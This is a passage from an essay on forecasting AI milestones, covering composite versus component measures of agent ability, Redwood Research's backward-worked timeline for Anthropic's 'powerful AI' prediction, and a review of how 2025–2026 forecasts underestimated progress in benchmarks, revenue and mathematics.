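Forecasters who only check whether the agent completes half of its projects will see the milestone arrive suddenly, with the last improvement. If they also track its score on each part, they can see beforehand that only execution is holding it back. The overall completion rate doesn't show this, because an agent that scored 0.74 on every part would also complete 41 per cent of its projects, but with lower scores on two of the parts.

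Researchers could test prediction, planning and execution separately. They could test prediction by scoring an agent's forecasts of how several plans would turn out, planning by having the same experienced team carry out an AI's plan and a consultant's, and execution by giving the agent a plan that people have already used successfully. Ngo made a similar distinction in 2023, predicting that by the end of 2025 AI would more likely than not write better multi-step plans than any individual human across a wide range of fields, but that the best humans would still be better at sticking to a plan over several days.

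However, the parts are not independent. An agent that forecasts poorly may still succeed by trial and error, and an excellent planner may need less skill at execution. Developers could also raise the score for one part without making agents more useful. A composite milestone avoids these problems because it measures performance on the whole job.

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 shows what can go wrong with a composite milestone that has no intermediate steps. The description includes intellectual ability at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields and the ability to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* translated this description into checkable abilities, such as fully automating AI research, and put the chance of AI reaching them on time at about 6 per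 cent. It also argued that Anthropic had made too few predictions for earlier dates for anyone to tell whether the forecast was on course.

Redwood Research therefore worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027. To meet that timetable, AI would have to make research engineers 1.8 times as productive by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September. These milestones are useful in principle, but the same disagreement about uplift makes it hard to tell whether they have been met. Anthropic's staff reported a coding speed-up of 4 times in April, which is ahead of the timetable, while Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 times in August is well behind it.

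Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code by about September 2025 and might write essentially all code by about March 2026. Redwood Research thought the first prediction had not come true and that the share of code was a poor measure. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20 to 40 per cent when AI was probably already writing most of their code.

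Forecasters should track a composite milestone closely tied to AI's consequences, such as AI research reaching a given speed, and measure prediction, planning and execution separately to learn how near that milestone is. If they could track only one, the composite would be better for deciding when to act, because AI can score well on each part and still fail when it has to combine them.

### How forecasts of AI milestones have fared

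In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their predictions with what had happened and judged them about right overall.

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own.

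| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80 per cent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
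| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also treated benchmark scores as rising by equal steps. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent in a year, the same trend would take it to about 8 per cent the next year, not 6.

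In January 2026, Cotra forecast that METR's 50 per cent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, deliberately going above the long-run trend. Less than two months later, a new model's horizon was about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

*AI 2027* is a partial exception. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and by August the group's estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It was furthest off on how prominent AI would be in public opinion, and it wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

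Forecasts of AI's wider effects were generally more accurate than forecasts of its capabilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic output by late 2026, and there has been none. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that effects lag behind capabilities, though revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected.

Forecasts were most clearly wrong about mathematics. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize, and six were still open at the time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that AI had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that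 about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that the proof consists of 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step is valid.

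The wording of such a question can change how it resolves. A question about a valid proof would resolve "yes", while one about winning the prize would still be open because the prizes remain unclaimed. A question that required AI to work alone might exclude Alpöge's proof but not OpenAI's, since the mathematicians who coordinated OpenAI's agents didn't contribute as experts on the subject.

An event given a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in 20, so this failure alone proves little. The other misses make bad luck a less convincing explanation, but the misses are not independent. Anyone who expected the faster trend to end in 2025 would have forecast too low on nearly every line of Todd's table, so the table may record one large mistake instead of five. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think AI is a special problem for forecasters.

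Alexander writes that AI systems that make forecasts, like people, have underestimated AI progress every year. These systems learn from text that people wrote and often see people's forecasts or market prices, so they may have inherited the error. Matching people on questions about elections and wars therefore doesn't show that an AI system can predict when the next AI milestone will arrive. A tournament that scored questions about AI separately would show whether AI systems are getting better at forecasting AI progress, but the questions would need to cover several years, since a single surprise can decide most of the answers in any one year.
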